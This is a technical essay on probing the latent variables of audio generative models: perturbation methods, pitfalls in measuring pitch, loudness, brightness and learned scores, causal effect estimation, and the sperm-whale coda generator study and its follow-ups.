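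Comparing effects inside and outside the range would distinguish between the two readings. For each variable k, let eₖ be the average change in the feature when zₖ goes from −1 to 1, and let Eₖ be the average change when it goes from −15 to 15, using the same random values for the other variables. If extremes amplify what the model normally does, eₖ and Eₖ should have the same sign, and the variables with the largest in-range effects should also have the largest extreme effects. If the signs or rankings disagree, the extreme effects are not just amplified versions of the in-range effects.

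Beguš ran a similar test at ±4.5. He generated 100 outputs for each of the 25 variables with the highest regression estimates and for each of six lower-ranked ones. The regression was fitted only to latents inside the training range, but its estimates predicted which variables would produce more [s] outside it (p < 0.0001). Several low-ranked variables left the rate of [s] near the 7% baseline. A general side effect of leaving the range would be unlikely to affect mainly the variables that already mattered inside it, so I think this is good evidence for his reading, at least up to 4.5.

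The test is better evidence about ranking than about sign, because Beguš seems to have pushed each variable only in the direction indicated by the regression. Two exceptions, z₄₁ and z₉₈, gave many outputs with [s] at ±4.5, but the hiss stopped once their values returned to the training range. Beguš set them aside because the model had probably not learned to encode [s] with them. He too therefore requires effects at extreme values to agree with those inside the training range, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Agreement fails in the sperm-whale model for some average effects on frequency, which are negative over the full range but positive above 1. Extreme values are most useful for finding candidate variables, whose effects a researcher can then measure inside the training range with a larger sample.

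### Gaussian latents

Many models draw their latents or starting noise from a Gaussian distribution, whose samples lie at a typical distance from the origin even though it has no hard boundary like ±1. If each of D coordinates has mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm has mean D and variance 2D. The norm is therefore close to √D, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large D is. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) gives the example of 100 dimensions, where nearly every random vector has a length close to 10. *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (2025) found that the squared norms of an image VAE's latents, which have 1,024 coordinates, were concentrated around 1,024.

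This is a problem when interpolating between two latents in a straight line. The midpoint of two independent Gaussian vectors has a typical norm of √(D/2). In 100 dimensions that is about 7.1, roughly four standard deviations below the usual norm. The uniform prior has a similar problem. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) shows that linear interpolation cannot preserve any latent distribution with a finite mean. A weak sound at the midpoint may therefore come from the unusual norm rather than from mixing the two sounds.

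Spherical interpolation follows an arc instead. If θ is the angle between latents z₁ and z₂, the point a fraction s of the way along is

z(s) = [sin((1 − s)θ) / sin θ] · z₁ + [sin(sθ) / sin θ] · z₂.

*A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that independent Gaussian vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions. Spherical interpolation therefore gives each latent a weight of about 0.71 at the midpoint, instead of the 0.5 used in linear interpolation, which keeps the norm near √D, where D is the number of dimensions. If the endpoints have different norms, the norm along the path can fall outside the range between them. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) says the method is hard to extend beyond interpolation and cites poor results for latents recovered from real images.

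Renormalisation is simpler. After moving the latent, the researcher rescales it to the typical norm:

z′ = √D · (z + αd) / ‖z + αd‖.

Rescaling interpolated latents to norm √D changes the endpoints slightly unless they already have that norm. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) describes an alternative that sets the norm to a weighted average of the endpoints' norms, which reproduces both endpoints exactly.

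Rescaling a latent after a perturbation changes every coordinate. In 100 dimensions, a step of 15 perpendicular to a typical latent raises the norm from 10 to about 18, so rescaling it back to 10 shrinks the other coordinates by 45%. If the sound changes, the cause could be the step or the shrinkage. A fair control would shrink the other coordinates by the same amount without taking the step.

The norm is also a poor way to detect too large a step in a large latent. Half a minute of music from *Stable Audio 3* has a latent of about 83,000 numbers, with a typical norm of about 287.5. A step of 15 in one coordinate raises that norm by only 0.4, even though it puts the coordinate 15 standard deviations from its mean. In a VAE with many collapsed coordinates, such as RAVE, most of the norm can come from coordinates that barely affect the sound. It is safer to compare each step with the spread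 of the coordinate or direction being moved.

### One frame or all of them

When the latent is a sequence z₁, …, z_T, the researcher can add αd to one frame or to every frame. Adding it to every frame makes the change √T times as large in norm. RAVE encodes four seconds of sound as about 86 frames, so shifting all of them moves the latent about nine times as far as shifting one.

Shifting one frame tests when and where the decoder responds. In a convolutional decoder, the effect should stay near that frame because each filter covers only a limited stretch of time. But the shifted frame no longer matches its neighbours, and the decoder may produce a click at the join. A click spreads energy over many frequencies, so it can raise the spectral centroid even if d is unrelated to brightness.

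Shifting every frame avoids a jump between shifted and unshifted frames, and suits features that last for the whole sound, such as overall brightness. It also changes silences and note onsets, where the same shift may have a different effect. For a linear decoder, the waveform change from shifting all frames equals the sum of the changes from shifting each frame separately. In a real decoder, the difference between that sum and the actual change shows how much the frames interact.

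A small shift to every frame of a diffusion or flow model's starting noise can be extreme. Half a minute of audio in *Stable Audio 3* has about 323 frames. If the noise is independent with variance 1, the average of one coordinate over time has a standard deviation of 1/√323, or about 0.056. Adding 1 to that coordinate in every frame leaves each frame looking ordinary but moves the average by 18 standard deviations. The total norm rises by only about 0.6, less than its normal variation.

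Vibrato, a regular wobble in pitch, depends on how the latents change over time, so neither kind of shift suits it. A constant shift leaves the differences between successive frames unchanged. To test for a vibrato control, a researcher could add α·sin(2πrt)·d to the frame at time t, where r is the wobble rate, and check whether the output's pitch follows the sine wave.

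## Measuring what changed in the sound

To check whether the pitch follows that sine wave, a researcher needs a tool that turns a waveform into a pitch curve. Every other output feature also needs a measurement tool, and all these tools make errors. Random errors only make the link between latent and feature harder to see. Errors that depend on the latent are more serious, because they can make a feature appear to change when it hasn't.

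### Pitch and tempo

McCallum and Grierson measured pitch with pYIN, which relies on the fact that a periodic sound matches itself when shifted by one period. For each lag τ, the tracker computes the mismatch

d(τ) = Σₙ (xₙ − xₙ₊τ)²,

where xₙ is the nth audio sample. The shortest lag with a mismatch close to zero gives the period T, and F0 = 1/T. Since "close to zero" is a matter of judgement, pYIN tries many thresholds and then picks a smooth path through the candidate pitches. Paek and colleagues used CREPE, a neural network that learned to estimate pitch from examples with known F0.

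Either tracker can be wrong by an octave. In pYIN's case, a sound with period T also matches itself at 2T, and noise in the output may make the match at 2T the better one. The estimate is then an octave too low. It can also be an octave too high when the odd-numbered partials (partials are the separate frequencies that make up a tone) are weak. The even-numbered partials repeat every half period, so if the odd ones hold only 5% of the power, the mismatch between the sound and a copy of itself shifted by T/2 is about a tenth of the average over all lags. Trackers of this type often accept a mismatch that small. A latent direction that only weakens the odd partials could therefore appear to raise the pitch by an octave.

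Even a few octave errors can distort an average pitch estimate. Suppose a perturbation adds noise without changing the pitch, and the share of outputs with a downward octave error rises from 2% to 12%. The average estimate falls by 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 semitones. The median is safer as long as most estimates are right. Rejecting low-confidence estimates also helps, but if the perturbation makes more outputs noisy, the outputs that remain before and after it are no longer comparable, so the number rejected at each step size is worth reporting.

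McCallum and Grierson chose the steadiest 100 milliseconds in each clip, which guards against such errors but would also hide most of the effect of a latent that controls vibrato. They measured the model's input recordings rather than its output. When a model trained on drums processes a string recording, the pitch label describes the strings, and the output may have no clear pitch.

Tempo estimates can be off by a factor of two, like octave errors in pitch. Estimators detect regular spacing between note onsets, and a drum pattern at 70 beats per minute with strong strokes halfway between the beats has the same onset spacing as one at 140. A latent that only adds those strokes may therefore seem to double the tempo. Short clips make tempo harder to estimate because they contain few beats, about four in four seconds at 60 beats per minute. McCallum and Grierson took tempo from the sample library's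 metadata for drums and strings, and ran a beat tracker over whole tracks for vocals. Newly generated sound has no metadata, so the estimator has to work from the audio alone.

### Level and loudness

The usual measure of level is the root mean square of the N samples in a stretch of sound:

RMS = √((1/N) Σₙ xₙ²).

Doubling every sample doubles the RMS, a rise of about 6 dB, but the sound does not seem twice as loud. *Autoencoding sensory substitution* (2019) describes perceived loudness as roughly logarithmic in intensity, though this cannot hold at silence, where the logarithm has no finite value. The ear is also much less sensitive to deep bass than to frequencies around 3,000 Hz. A latent that moves energy from the bass to the midrange can therefore make a sound seem louder without changing its RMS.

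Paek and colleagues sorted RMS values into 20 bins of equal width. If the bins run from zero to the maximum, the top bin spans less than half a decibel, while the bottom one covers everything more than 26 dB below the maximum. The bins can therefore miss a large change in a quiet passage but register a barely audible one in a loud passage. Their pitch bins follow semitones, so a probe's accuracy on pitch is not directly comparable with its accuracy on loudness.

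Level also interferes with other measurements. *Automated Parameter Sensitivity Ranking in Audio Synthesis* matches the loudness of all clips before comparing their spectra, so that a control that only makes the sound louder is not mistaken for a timbre control. The same step works for latent perturbations if the researcher records the level first. Otherwise, the results will miss real effects on loudness.

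### Brightness depends on pitch

If a spectrum has amplitude aₖ at frequency fₖ, its centroid C and bandwidth B are

C = Σ fₖaₖ / Σ aₖ,

B = √(Σ aₖ(fₖ − C)² / Σ aₖ).

Take a tone with partials of amplitude 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at 220, 440 and 660 Hz. Its centroid is

(220 + 220 + 220) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 360 Hz.

Doubling the pitch with the same partial amplitudes moves the partials to 440, 880 and 1,320 Hz, and the centroid to 720 Hz. It also doubles the bandwidth, from about 170 to 339 Hz. Changing F0 alone would therefore change three of the four features in McCallum and Grierson's study, so a latent that changes only pitch appears to control brightness as well.

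The simplest correction is to divide the centroid by F0. In the example the ratio is 1.64 before and after, so the apparent brightness effect disappears. But many real sounds do not behave like this tone. A voice has resonances that stay roughly in place as the pitch rises, so its centroid rises by less than its F0. If the centroid stays at 1,000 Hz while F0 goes from 220 to 440 Hz, the ratio drops from 4.5 to 2.3, as it would for a darker sound, although the centroid has not moved.

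Stratifying avoids that assumption by comparing only outputs with nearly the same F0. Cameron and Blackwell did something similar when they scored the separation of guitar timbres at a fixed pitch. The drawback is that each group may contain few outputs. A regression can use all of them:

log C = b₀ + b₁ log F0 + b₂α,

where α is the size of the latent step. The partial effect b₂ estimates how brightness changes with the latent at constant pitch. Dividing by F0 amounts to assuming that b₁ = 1, whereas the regression estimates b₁ from the data. It cannot separate the two effects if α fixes the pitch completely, so the starting latents should cover a range of pitches.

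None of these corrections deals with noise, which affects the centroid far more than its audibility would suggest. Add to the 220 Hz tone a hiss spread evenly from 0 to 22,050 Hz, with a tenth of the tone's summed amplitude. The centroid becomes

(360 + 0.1 × 11,025) / 1.1 ≈ 1,330 Hz.

In a spectrum with 1,025 frequency bins, that hiss is about 75 dB below the fundamental in each bin. Near-silent moments contain mostly hiss, so a latent that shortens a note can also raise the note's average centroid. Weighting each moment by its energy reduces this effect.

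### Distances between sounds

A researcher can measure the distance between the spectrograms of the original and perturbed sounds instead of choosing a feature. This avoids the phase problem of raw waveforms, but the distance is a poor measure of how much the pitch has changed.

Turian and Henry (2020), in *I'm Sorry for Your Loss*, tested this with pure tones between 30 and 4,000 Hz. In each trial they took a target tone and a second tone of a different pitch and level, then made a third by moving the second further from the target in pitch. A sensible distance should rank the third tone as further from the target than the second. They ran 1,000 trials for each condition and repeated the test with changes in level. A discerning listener could plausibly detect a shift of 30 cents (0.3 of a semitone), and anyone with normal hearing would easily notice one of 600 cents (half an octave). Ranking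 the tones at random would score 0.5.

| Distance based on | Pitch, 30 cents | Pitch, 600 cents | Level, 2 dB | Level, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 0.574 | 0.695 | 0.518 | 0.514 |
| Spectrograms at six time scales | 0.905 | 0.978 | 0.530 | 0.531 |
| MFCCs (a summary of spectral shape) | 0.603 | 0.648 | 0.931 | 0.999 |
| Logarithm of the centroid | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.518 |
| NSynth WaveNet (trained on musical notes) | 0.588 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.938 |
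| VGGish (trained on audio from internet video) | 0.536 | 0.652 | 0.595 | 0.636 |
| OpenL3 (trained on internet video and its audio) | 0.594 | 0.989 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (trained on speech) | 0.727 | 0.831 | 0.682 | 0.738 |

The ordinary spectrogram does badly because the distance compares each frequency bin only with itself. If two tones have spectra of size A and B with no bins in common, the squared distance between them is

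A² + B².

Frequency does not appear in this expression, so the distance is the same whether the tones are five semitones or three octaves apart. With a window of 2,048 samples at 44,100 samples a second, two tones stop overlapping appreciably once they are about 86 Hz apart, which is roughly three semitones above 440 Hz. The expression also explains the failures involving level, because lowering B always lowers the distance, even if the second tone was already too quiet. So a perturbation that changes the pitch and makes the sound quieter can look smaller than one that changes the pitch alone.

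The centroid ranks pitch perfectly here because a pure tone's centroid is its frequency, which is not true of a voice or a band. Its derivatives are much less reliable. When Turian and Henry used automatic differentiation instead of a 30-cent step, accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.515. Anyone who computes the centroid's gradient with respect to a latent should therefore check it against the effect of a small finite step.

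### Learned scores

Musicians also care about properties with no simple formula, such as mood or genre. CLAP, a model trained on sounds paired with captions, has one encoder for audio and another for text, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. The score for a sound x and a caption c is the cosine similarity of their vectors,

s(x, c) = A(x) · T(c) / (‖A(x)‖ ‖T(c)‖),

where A and T are the two encoders. MuQ scores music against text in a similar way. LPAPS compares two sounds by the distance between a pretrained network's activations on each. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, rely on all three, with MuQ and CLAP for the presence of a concept and LPAPS for how much of the original sound survives.

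These scores are convenient, but they have no physical units. A higher similarity to "fast tempo" does not give the change in beats per minute, and it could come from louder drums if loud drums and fast tempos occur together in the training data. LPAPS cannot separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, a difficulty Staniszewski and colleagues acknowledge when they note that a faster tempo inevitably alters a song's structure. Turian and Henry's neural results also suggest that a network's output may barely change when the sound changes in a way any listener would notice. Turian and Henry tested only the final layers, though, and caution that pitch may still be recoverable from these networks, so LPAPS would need to be tested separately.

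High benchmark accuracy does not guarantee that a music analysis system reliably measures changes in sound. Sturm (2016) suspected as much in *The “Horse” Inside*, which looks for the causes of such systems' high scores. He later examined MusiCNN, a network that assigns tags such as genres and instruments. On one standard dataset, *musicnn* (2019) reports a ROC-AUC of 90.69%, meaning that the network scores a clip with a given tag above one without it roughly 91% of the time. Yet Sturm found that its predictions shift with input level alone, as McCallum and Grierson report. The same excerpt taken from different source recordings also produced markedly different tags.

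A latent that only changes the volume could therefore appear to control genre. One control is to give the original sound x the same RMS as the perturbed sound x′ before scoring it:

Δs = s(x′) − s(gx), where g = RMS(x′) / RMS(x).

In *Tuning Frequency Dependency in Music Classification*, Qin and Lerch (2019) tested a genre classifier on retuned music that listeners would still put in the same category. This is another check that suits any learned score. If a change that leaves the category the same to listeners moves the score about as much as a latent perturbation does, the latent result means little.

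Generated audio is an even harder test, because most of these tools were developed on natural recordings. *Sound and Music Biases in Deep Music Transcription Models* (2025) found that every transcription system it tested was sensitive to changes in genre, and a distorted output from an extreme latent is probably further from the systems' training data than an unfamiliar genre. The same concern applies to simpler detectors, such as the click detector that Beguš, Leban and Gero ran on generated whale codas. A researcher can estimate the loss of accuracy by taking sounds with known features, adding the kinds of hiss, clicks and clipping that the generator produces, and measuring how much the tool's error grows.

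### Listening tests and features nobody listed

Listeners can check the results without any of these tools. *On Evaluation Validity in Music Autotagging* (2014) describes a test with 32 30-second clips: eight with singing, eight without, and transformed versions of all sixteen. This design can show whether a transformation changes what people hear. If a tagger's "vocals" label changes while the listeners' answers stay the same, the tagger was relying on something other than the voice.

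How well automatic measures agree with listeners can depend on the type of sound. *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of speech through commercial hearing aids with HASPIv2, an automatic measure of intelligibility. The two correlated moderately in loud scenes but only weakly in quiet ones. The researchers then trained their own predictor on the difference between the processed sound and a clean reference, represented by 768 numbers from a 12-layer speech network. Its predictions followed the ratings closely, even for devices that were not in the training data. When the researchers varied the sound in known ways, too little amplification above 1,000 Hz lowered the predicted rating in both loud and quiet scenes, while reducing the noise helped mainly in loud ones. Music generators would need their own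 comparison, but combining ratings with controlled changes would suit CLAP or MuQ well.

Staniszewski and colleagues say that listeners' preferences in their study were consistent with their automatic metrics. This supports their ranking of steering methods, but it is weaker support for each individual score, because listeners can agree with a ranking even if the tempo score partly measures drums.

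A study cannot find an effect on a feature it does not measure. Paek and colleagues measured three properties, and McCallum and Grierson measured four. Playing a piano note backwards does not change its RMS, overall magnitude spectrum or F0. A latent that reversed notes would therefore score close to zero on most of these features, although listeners would easily hear the difference.

A triangle test can detect such changes without a list of features. Listeners hear three sounds, two of them identical, and pick the odd one out. Guessing gives one correct answer in three, so 15 correct answers in 30 independent trials would be significant at the 5% level. The test shows that something audible changed but not what changed, so researchers can also ask listeners to describe what they hear. In *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition*, Szojak and Praher (2025) had listeners describe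 in their own words concepts found inside a model that predicts the emotion of music. For one concept, the descriptions had no clear common theme. The concept may have mixed several properties, or the listeners may have lacked a shared word for what they heard.

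## Estimating the effect of a latent variable on an output feature

With a reliable measurement of a feature, a researcher can estimate how much a latent changes it. Generators make this unusually easy. In a drug trial each patient receives one dose, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to another. A researcher can rerun a generator with only the chosen latent changed, so that latent must have caused any difference in the sound. (If the model adds fresh noise during generation, the researcher has to reuse that noise too.)

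### Average effects and dose-response curves

Take N random draws of the other latents and call each draw a unit. Let Yᵢ(t) be the measured feature for unit i when the chosen latent has the value t. Averaging over the units at each value gives the dose-response curve,

μ(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ Yᵢ(t).

The average effect of moving the latent from a baseline t₀ to t is

τ(t) = μ(t) − μ(t₀).

Using the same units at every value also makes the estimate more precise. If the feature has variance σ² at both values and its measurements at the two values have correlation ρ across N units, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N. With ρ = 0.8, the researcher needs a fifth as many units to reach the same precision as with new draws at each value.

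In a drug trial the natural baseline is no drug, but a latent has no obvious equivalent. The incremental effect avoids the choice by averaging the slope over M small steps:

θ = (1/M) Σⱼ [μ(tⱼ) − μ(tⱼ₋₁)] / (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁).

When the steps are equal, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

θ = [μ(t_M) − μ(t₀)] / (t_M − t₀).

The incremental effect over a range is therefore the slope between its two ends. A feature that rises and then falls back to its starting value has an incremental effect of zero, so the whole curve is worth examining.

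The dose can also be the size of a random perturbation. *PoDAR* (2026) adds noise of increasing strength to the latents of four codecs and plots the distortion of the decoded speech. The noise follows each codec's own latent covariance, so a given strength displaces the latents by the same relative amount along every principal direction. A curve that stays flat up to higher noise strengths indicates a decoder that tolerates larger errors in its latents. The curve doesn't identify which direction controls which feature.

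### The sperm-whale experiment

In 2023, Beguš, Leban and Gero used this design to study sperm whale communication, which nobody understands. Sperm whales exchange codas, series of clicks lasting less than two seconds, which biologists classify by the number and timing of the clicks. The researchers trained fiwGAN, a variant of WaveGAN, on 2,209 codas of the five most common types from the eastern Caribbean, all of which have five clicks or fewer.

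fiwGAN divides its 100 latents into 95 noise variables and a code of five bits. A third network tries to work out the code from the generated sound, and training adjusts the generator to make the code recoverable. After training, Beguš, Leban and Gero drew 2,500 noise vectors and ran each one with a single bit at a series of values from −1 to 12.5, keeping the other four bits at zero. They stopped at 12.5 because the output became noisier at higher values and their click detector had to remain consistent. They call the method causal disentanglement with extreme values.

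The table gives the incremental effects on three features: the number of clicks, the mean frequency of the clicks, and the standard deviation of that frequency across the clicks in a coda. Each number is the average change in the feature per unit of the code.

| Bit | Clicks, full range | Clicks, above 1 | Mean frequency (Hz), full range | Mean frequency (Hz), above 1 | Frequency spread (Hz), full range | Frequency spread (Hz), above 1 |
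|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.028 | −0.082 | 62.15 | 128.58 | −21.17 | −10.42 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.079 | −30.07 | 10.99 | −21.99 | −10.42 |
| 2 | −0.039 | −0.087 | −44.55 | 4.56 | −35.85 | −30.74 |
| 3 | −0.007 | −0.038 | −45.48 | −8.71 | 7.37 | 21.09 |
| 4 | −0.046 | −0.083 | −53.95 | −15.18 | −34.01 | −21.83 |

Only bit 1 raises the number of clicks. Over the full range, only bit 0 raises the mean frequency, and only bit 3 makes the clicks less alike. Beguš, Leban and Gero conclude that these three bits encode click count, spectral mean and spectral regularity. The bits' curves overlap heavily between −1 and 1, which they treat as the training range, and separate above 1, where the bits without a primary effect on a feature mostly level off.

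The incremental effects also show that the bits differ little between −1 and 1. If the values of the code are evenly spaced, bit 1 adds 0.096 × 13.5 ≈ 1.3 clicks between −1 and 12.5, of which 0.079 × 11.5 ≈ 0.9 are added between 1 and 12.5. That leaves about 0.4 clicks between −1 and 1. The same calculation gives increases of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 for bits 0, 2, 3 and 4, so bits 0 and 2 have a larger effect than bit 1 in this range. The mean frequency falls by 510 to 650 Hz for each of the five bits over the same range.

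The baseline probably explains much of this shared movement. At −1 the output is often close to noise, so raising any bit may be enough to let clicks emerge. The code bits are Bernoulli variables in training, which normally take only the values 0 and 1, so −1 probably lies outside the training range. Comparing 0 with 1 would be a fairer test of what the bits do in ordinary use.

Above 1, bit 1 adds about one click, while bits 0, 2 and 4 each remove about one, so only the direction of its effect sets bit 1 apart. The evidence linking bit 0 to frequency is stronger, because above 1 bit 0 raises frequency by nearly 1,500 Hz, more than eight times the next largest change.

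### Spacing, regularity and the same units

A coda with more clicks usually has shorter gaps between them, so the researchers grouped the outputs by click count to analyze timing. In all ten groups, which ranged from two clicks to eleven, raising bit 1 shortened the average gap and made the gaps more even. No other bit was as consistent, although bit 3 came close for evenness.

The training data contained no codas with more than five clicks, yet the generator produced longer ones, and bit 1 made them faster and more regular. Real sperm whales' longer codas also tend to have shorter and more even gaps. This is impressive generalisation, though part of the regularity may come from the click detector. When several sets of peaks could be the clicks, the detector picks the most evenly spaced set, and noisier outputs probably have more candidate sets. But it would be odd for this selection rule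 to affect the results for bit 1 so much more consistently than those for bits 2 and 4.

Grouping by click count causes a subtler problem. Bit 1 changes the count, so a noise draw that gives five clicks at one value may give six at the other. The five-click group then contains different draws at each value, and an apparent effect on spacing could come from that difference. Grouping by pitch has the same problem if the latent changes pitch. One remedy is to keep only the draws whose click count is the same at both values, but the result then applies only to those draws.

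### How well the results hold up

Beguš, Leban and Gero repeated the click-count analysis with new noise draws and got almost exactly the same curves, so sampling error is small. They also fitted boosted regression trees to the measured outcomes and used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to find which latents mattered. Bit 1 was the most important input for click count. This makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of the averaging, but they fitted the trees to outputs of the same generator.

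Retraining is the more informative check. A separately trained model with six code bits also had one bit that mainly controlled click count, though another bit had some effect on it too. The main bit's index differed from the one in the first model, as expected, because training does not fix the order of the bits. The researchers report only click count for this second model, so the frequency results come from a single trained network.

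They also acknowledge that the code and the noise may interact, and say that a fully rigorous causal argument would need these interactions to cancel out over the random noise. That condition seems stricter than necessary for the average effect. Every value of the code receives the same random draws, so the difference in averages is causal even if the bit adds three clicks to some draws and removes one from others. Such interactions do make the average less useful for describing any one sound.

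In the study, bit 1 changed both the mean and the standard deviation of the click count across outputs, which is evidence of interactions. If the bit added the same number of clicks to every draw, the standard deviation would not change. With every draw run at every value, the researchers could also report the spread of the individual effects Yᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(t₀), which researchers cannot observe in a drug trial.

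### From the generator to the whales

The design of the experiment establishes that a code bit changes the generator's output, but not whether whales use the affected property to communicate. Beguš, Leban and Gero link the two by arguing that a model with only five bits has to use them for properties that are critical for producing convincing codas.

But the training rewards properties that a network can recover from the sound, and these may not matter to whales. Recordings also vary with depth, equipment and the size of the animal. A network could encode any of these in a bit, especially depth, since the air spaces in a whale's head shrink as it dives, which probably alters the spectrum of its clicks. The result is best read as a suggestion about where to look in real recordings.

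Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*. They analysed 1,375 codas from whales wearing recording tags, and removed the gaps between clicks to make the spectra easier to compare. Most codas fell into two groups, which they call a-codas and i-codas. A-codas have one spectral peak below 10,000 Hz, at about 5,780 Hz on average, and i-codas have two, at about 3,757 and 6,579 Hz. Both groups appeared in all ten whales they analysed in detail and on several of the traditional coda types. Some codas also had peaks that rose or fell from click to click, which the researchers compare to diphthongs. The two findings correspond loosely to the bits for spectral mean and spectral regularity, but the division into two groups had not been evident from the generator.

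In about 78% of codas, every click belonged to the same group. If each click in a five-click coda independently had a 65% chance of being a-type, roughly the share of a-codas, only 12% of codas would be uniform. However, a whale's depth and posture barely change between clicks less than two seconds apart, so a uniform coda does not by itself imply that the whale controls the spectrum.

The position of the spectral peak correlated with the whale's depth (r = 0.59) but hardly at all with its heading or roll. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues respond that both types occur at various depths, and that whales switch between them in consecutive codas. They also found rising and falling patterns in successive codas from one whale during a dive, which would be hard to explain by depth alone.

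The follow-up is not fully independent of the original study, because its tag recordings come from the same project, place and years (2014 to 2018) as the generator's training data. It confirms that the spectral patterns exist in the recordings, but an artefact of the tags could have affected both studies. For 17 codas, tags on two whales recorded nearly the same patterns, which is evidence against an effect of tag placement, though the sample is small.

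Marine biologists raised further objections in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*. Luke Rendell pointed out that each click consists of several pulses, which can create ripples in a recorded spectrum. He added that nobody has shown whales responding to the difference. Stephanie King suspected the pattern might reflect arousal, and Shane Gero, who worked on both studies, agreed that it could encode emotional state. Beguš said his team had found the same patterns in other laboratories' recordings but had not yet published that work.

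A blog post, *How articulate are the whales*, tested whether the two groups depended on the settings of the peak detector. In more than half of the combinations of settings tested, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. The post nevertheless argues that the second peak comes from interference between a click and its reflection inside the whale's head. The average spacing of the two peaks, about 2,800 Hz, would require a delay of 0.35 milliseconds, or half a metre of extra travel at the speed of sound in water, which is plausible in a head several metres long. The post's other argument, that muscles cannot move within a five-millisecond click, is weaker because, as commenters replied, a whale could adjust its anatomy between clicks or codas, and it might control the interference itself.

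Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, that a coda's type and its spectral group are related. The a-codas are generally longer, and the i-codas come in a short and a long form. According to National Geographic's *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'*, about half of the codas in the most common type were a-codas, while a-codas predominated in the other types analysed. Random ripples would be unlikely to produce such regularities, but arousal might, since it could affect length and spectrum together.

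In *Music of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) studied 1,952 codas from 63 recordings and grouped both the clicks and the whole codas by sound. Adding click types to timing information raised the accuracy of predicting a coda's acoustic group by 0.163. This supports the claim that timing alone does not fully describe a coda, but some improvement is to be expected because a coda's sound is made up of the sounds of its clicks. Differences in equipment also remain a concern because the file headers do not identify the original hydrophones.

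Background noise also complicates the classification. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* describes a study in which researchers detected more a-codas near ships and had more difficulty telling them from i-codas. The whales may have changed their calls, but noise could also have hidden the second peak of some i-codas, making them look like a-codas.

There is fairly good evidence that real codas differ in spectrum as well as timing, but weaker evidence that whales control the difference. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues say that no one has established a referential meaning for any coda. A playback experiment could test part of this by changing only a coda's spectrum and measuring whether whales respond differently.

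### What varying one latent at a time misses

If one latent controls the depth of a vibrato and another controls its rate, changing the rate has no effect on the sound when the depth is zero. A researcher who tests the second latent only at zero depth will conclude that it does nothing.

The simplest mathematical case is y = z₁z₂, where the two latents are independent and standard normal. Moving z₁ from −1 to 1 changes y by 2z₂, which is positive for half of the units and negative for the other half. Because z₂ has mean zero, the average and incremental effects are both zero and the dose-response curve is flat. Yet z₁ affects y for every unit except those with z₂ = 0, and the individual effects have a standard deviation of 2.

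In the whale experiment, interactions between a bit and the noise can appear in this spread because the noise varies. Interactions between two bits cannot, because the other four bits stay at zero. This is a significant gap, since the researchers chose five bits partly so that the model could combine them. Five bits give 32 on-off codes, and switching on one bit at a time covers only six of them, including the code with every bit off. For two bits, the interaction is

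I = μ(1, 1) − μ(1, 0) − μ(0, 1) + μ(0, 0),

where the two arguments are the settings of the bits. It is zero when their average effects simply add. Running all 32 codes on the same 2,500 noise draws would take 80,000 outputs and would reveal every interaction among the bits at those settings.

In software synthesisers, the measured effect of one control can depend heavily on where the others are fixed. *Automated Parameter Sensitivity Ranking in Audio Synthesis* ranks 76 controls of the TorchSynth synthesiser by moving each one while holding the others at 0.5. Repeating the test with the others at 0.25 or 0.75 gave rankings that correlated with the original at only 0.50 and 0.58. The main cause was a set of controls that route one signal to modulate another. Their neutral point is 0.5, so they seemed to have no effect there but entered the top ten at other settings.

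In the original test, two methods of scoring the controls agreed at 0.96. Both held the other controls at 0.5, so their agreement could not reveal the problem. The same caution applies when several estimators agree on data from one restricted experiment, as they did for the whale generator.

Sobol indices measure interactions by varying all the latents together. The first-order index of latent k is the share of the feature's variance that this latent explains on its own:

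Sₖ = Var(E[y | zₖ]) / Var(y).

The total index also includes every interaction that involves the latent:

Tₖ = E[Var(y | all latents except zₖ)] / Var(y).

For y = z₁z₂, the variance of y is 1. Knowing z₁ alone leaves the expected value of y at zero, so S₁ = 0. With z₂ fixed, the variance of y is z₂², which averages 1, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1. The total indices add up to 2 because each includes the interaction. For y = z₁ + z₂, which has no interaction, both indices are 0.5 for each latent.

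To estimate the indices, a researcher draws two independent latents, z and z′, and creates a hybrid z⁽ᵏ⁾ by replacing coordinate k of z with the one from z′. The total index is then

Tₖ = E[(y(z) − y(z⁽ᵏ⁾))²] / (2 Var(y)).

This is the same paired comparison as before, but with each difference squared so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. The first-order index uses the covariance between y(z′) and y(z⁽ᵏ⁾), whose inputs share only coordinate k. With N pairs and D latents, the calculation needs N(D + 2) outputs. For WaveGAN's 100 latents and 2,500 pairs, that is 255,000 sounds of about a second each. With the same number of pairs, a latent of 83,000 numbers, the size used in *Stable Audio 3*, would need more than 200 million half-minute excerpts.

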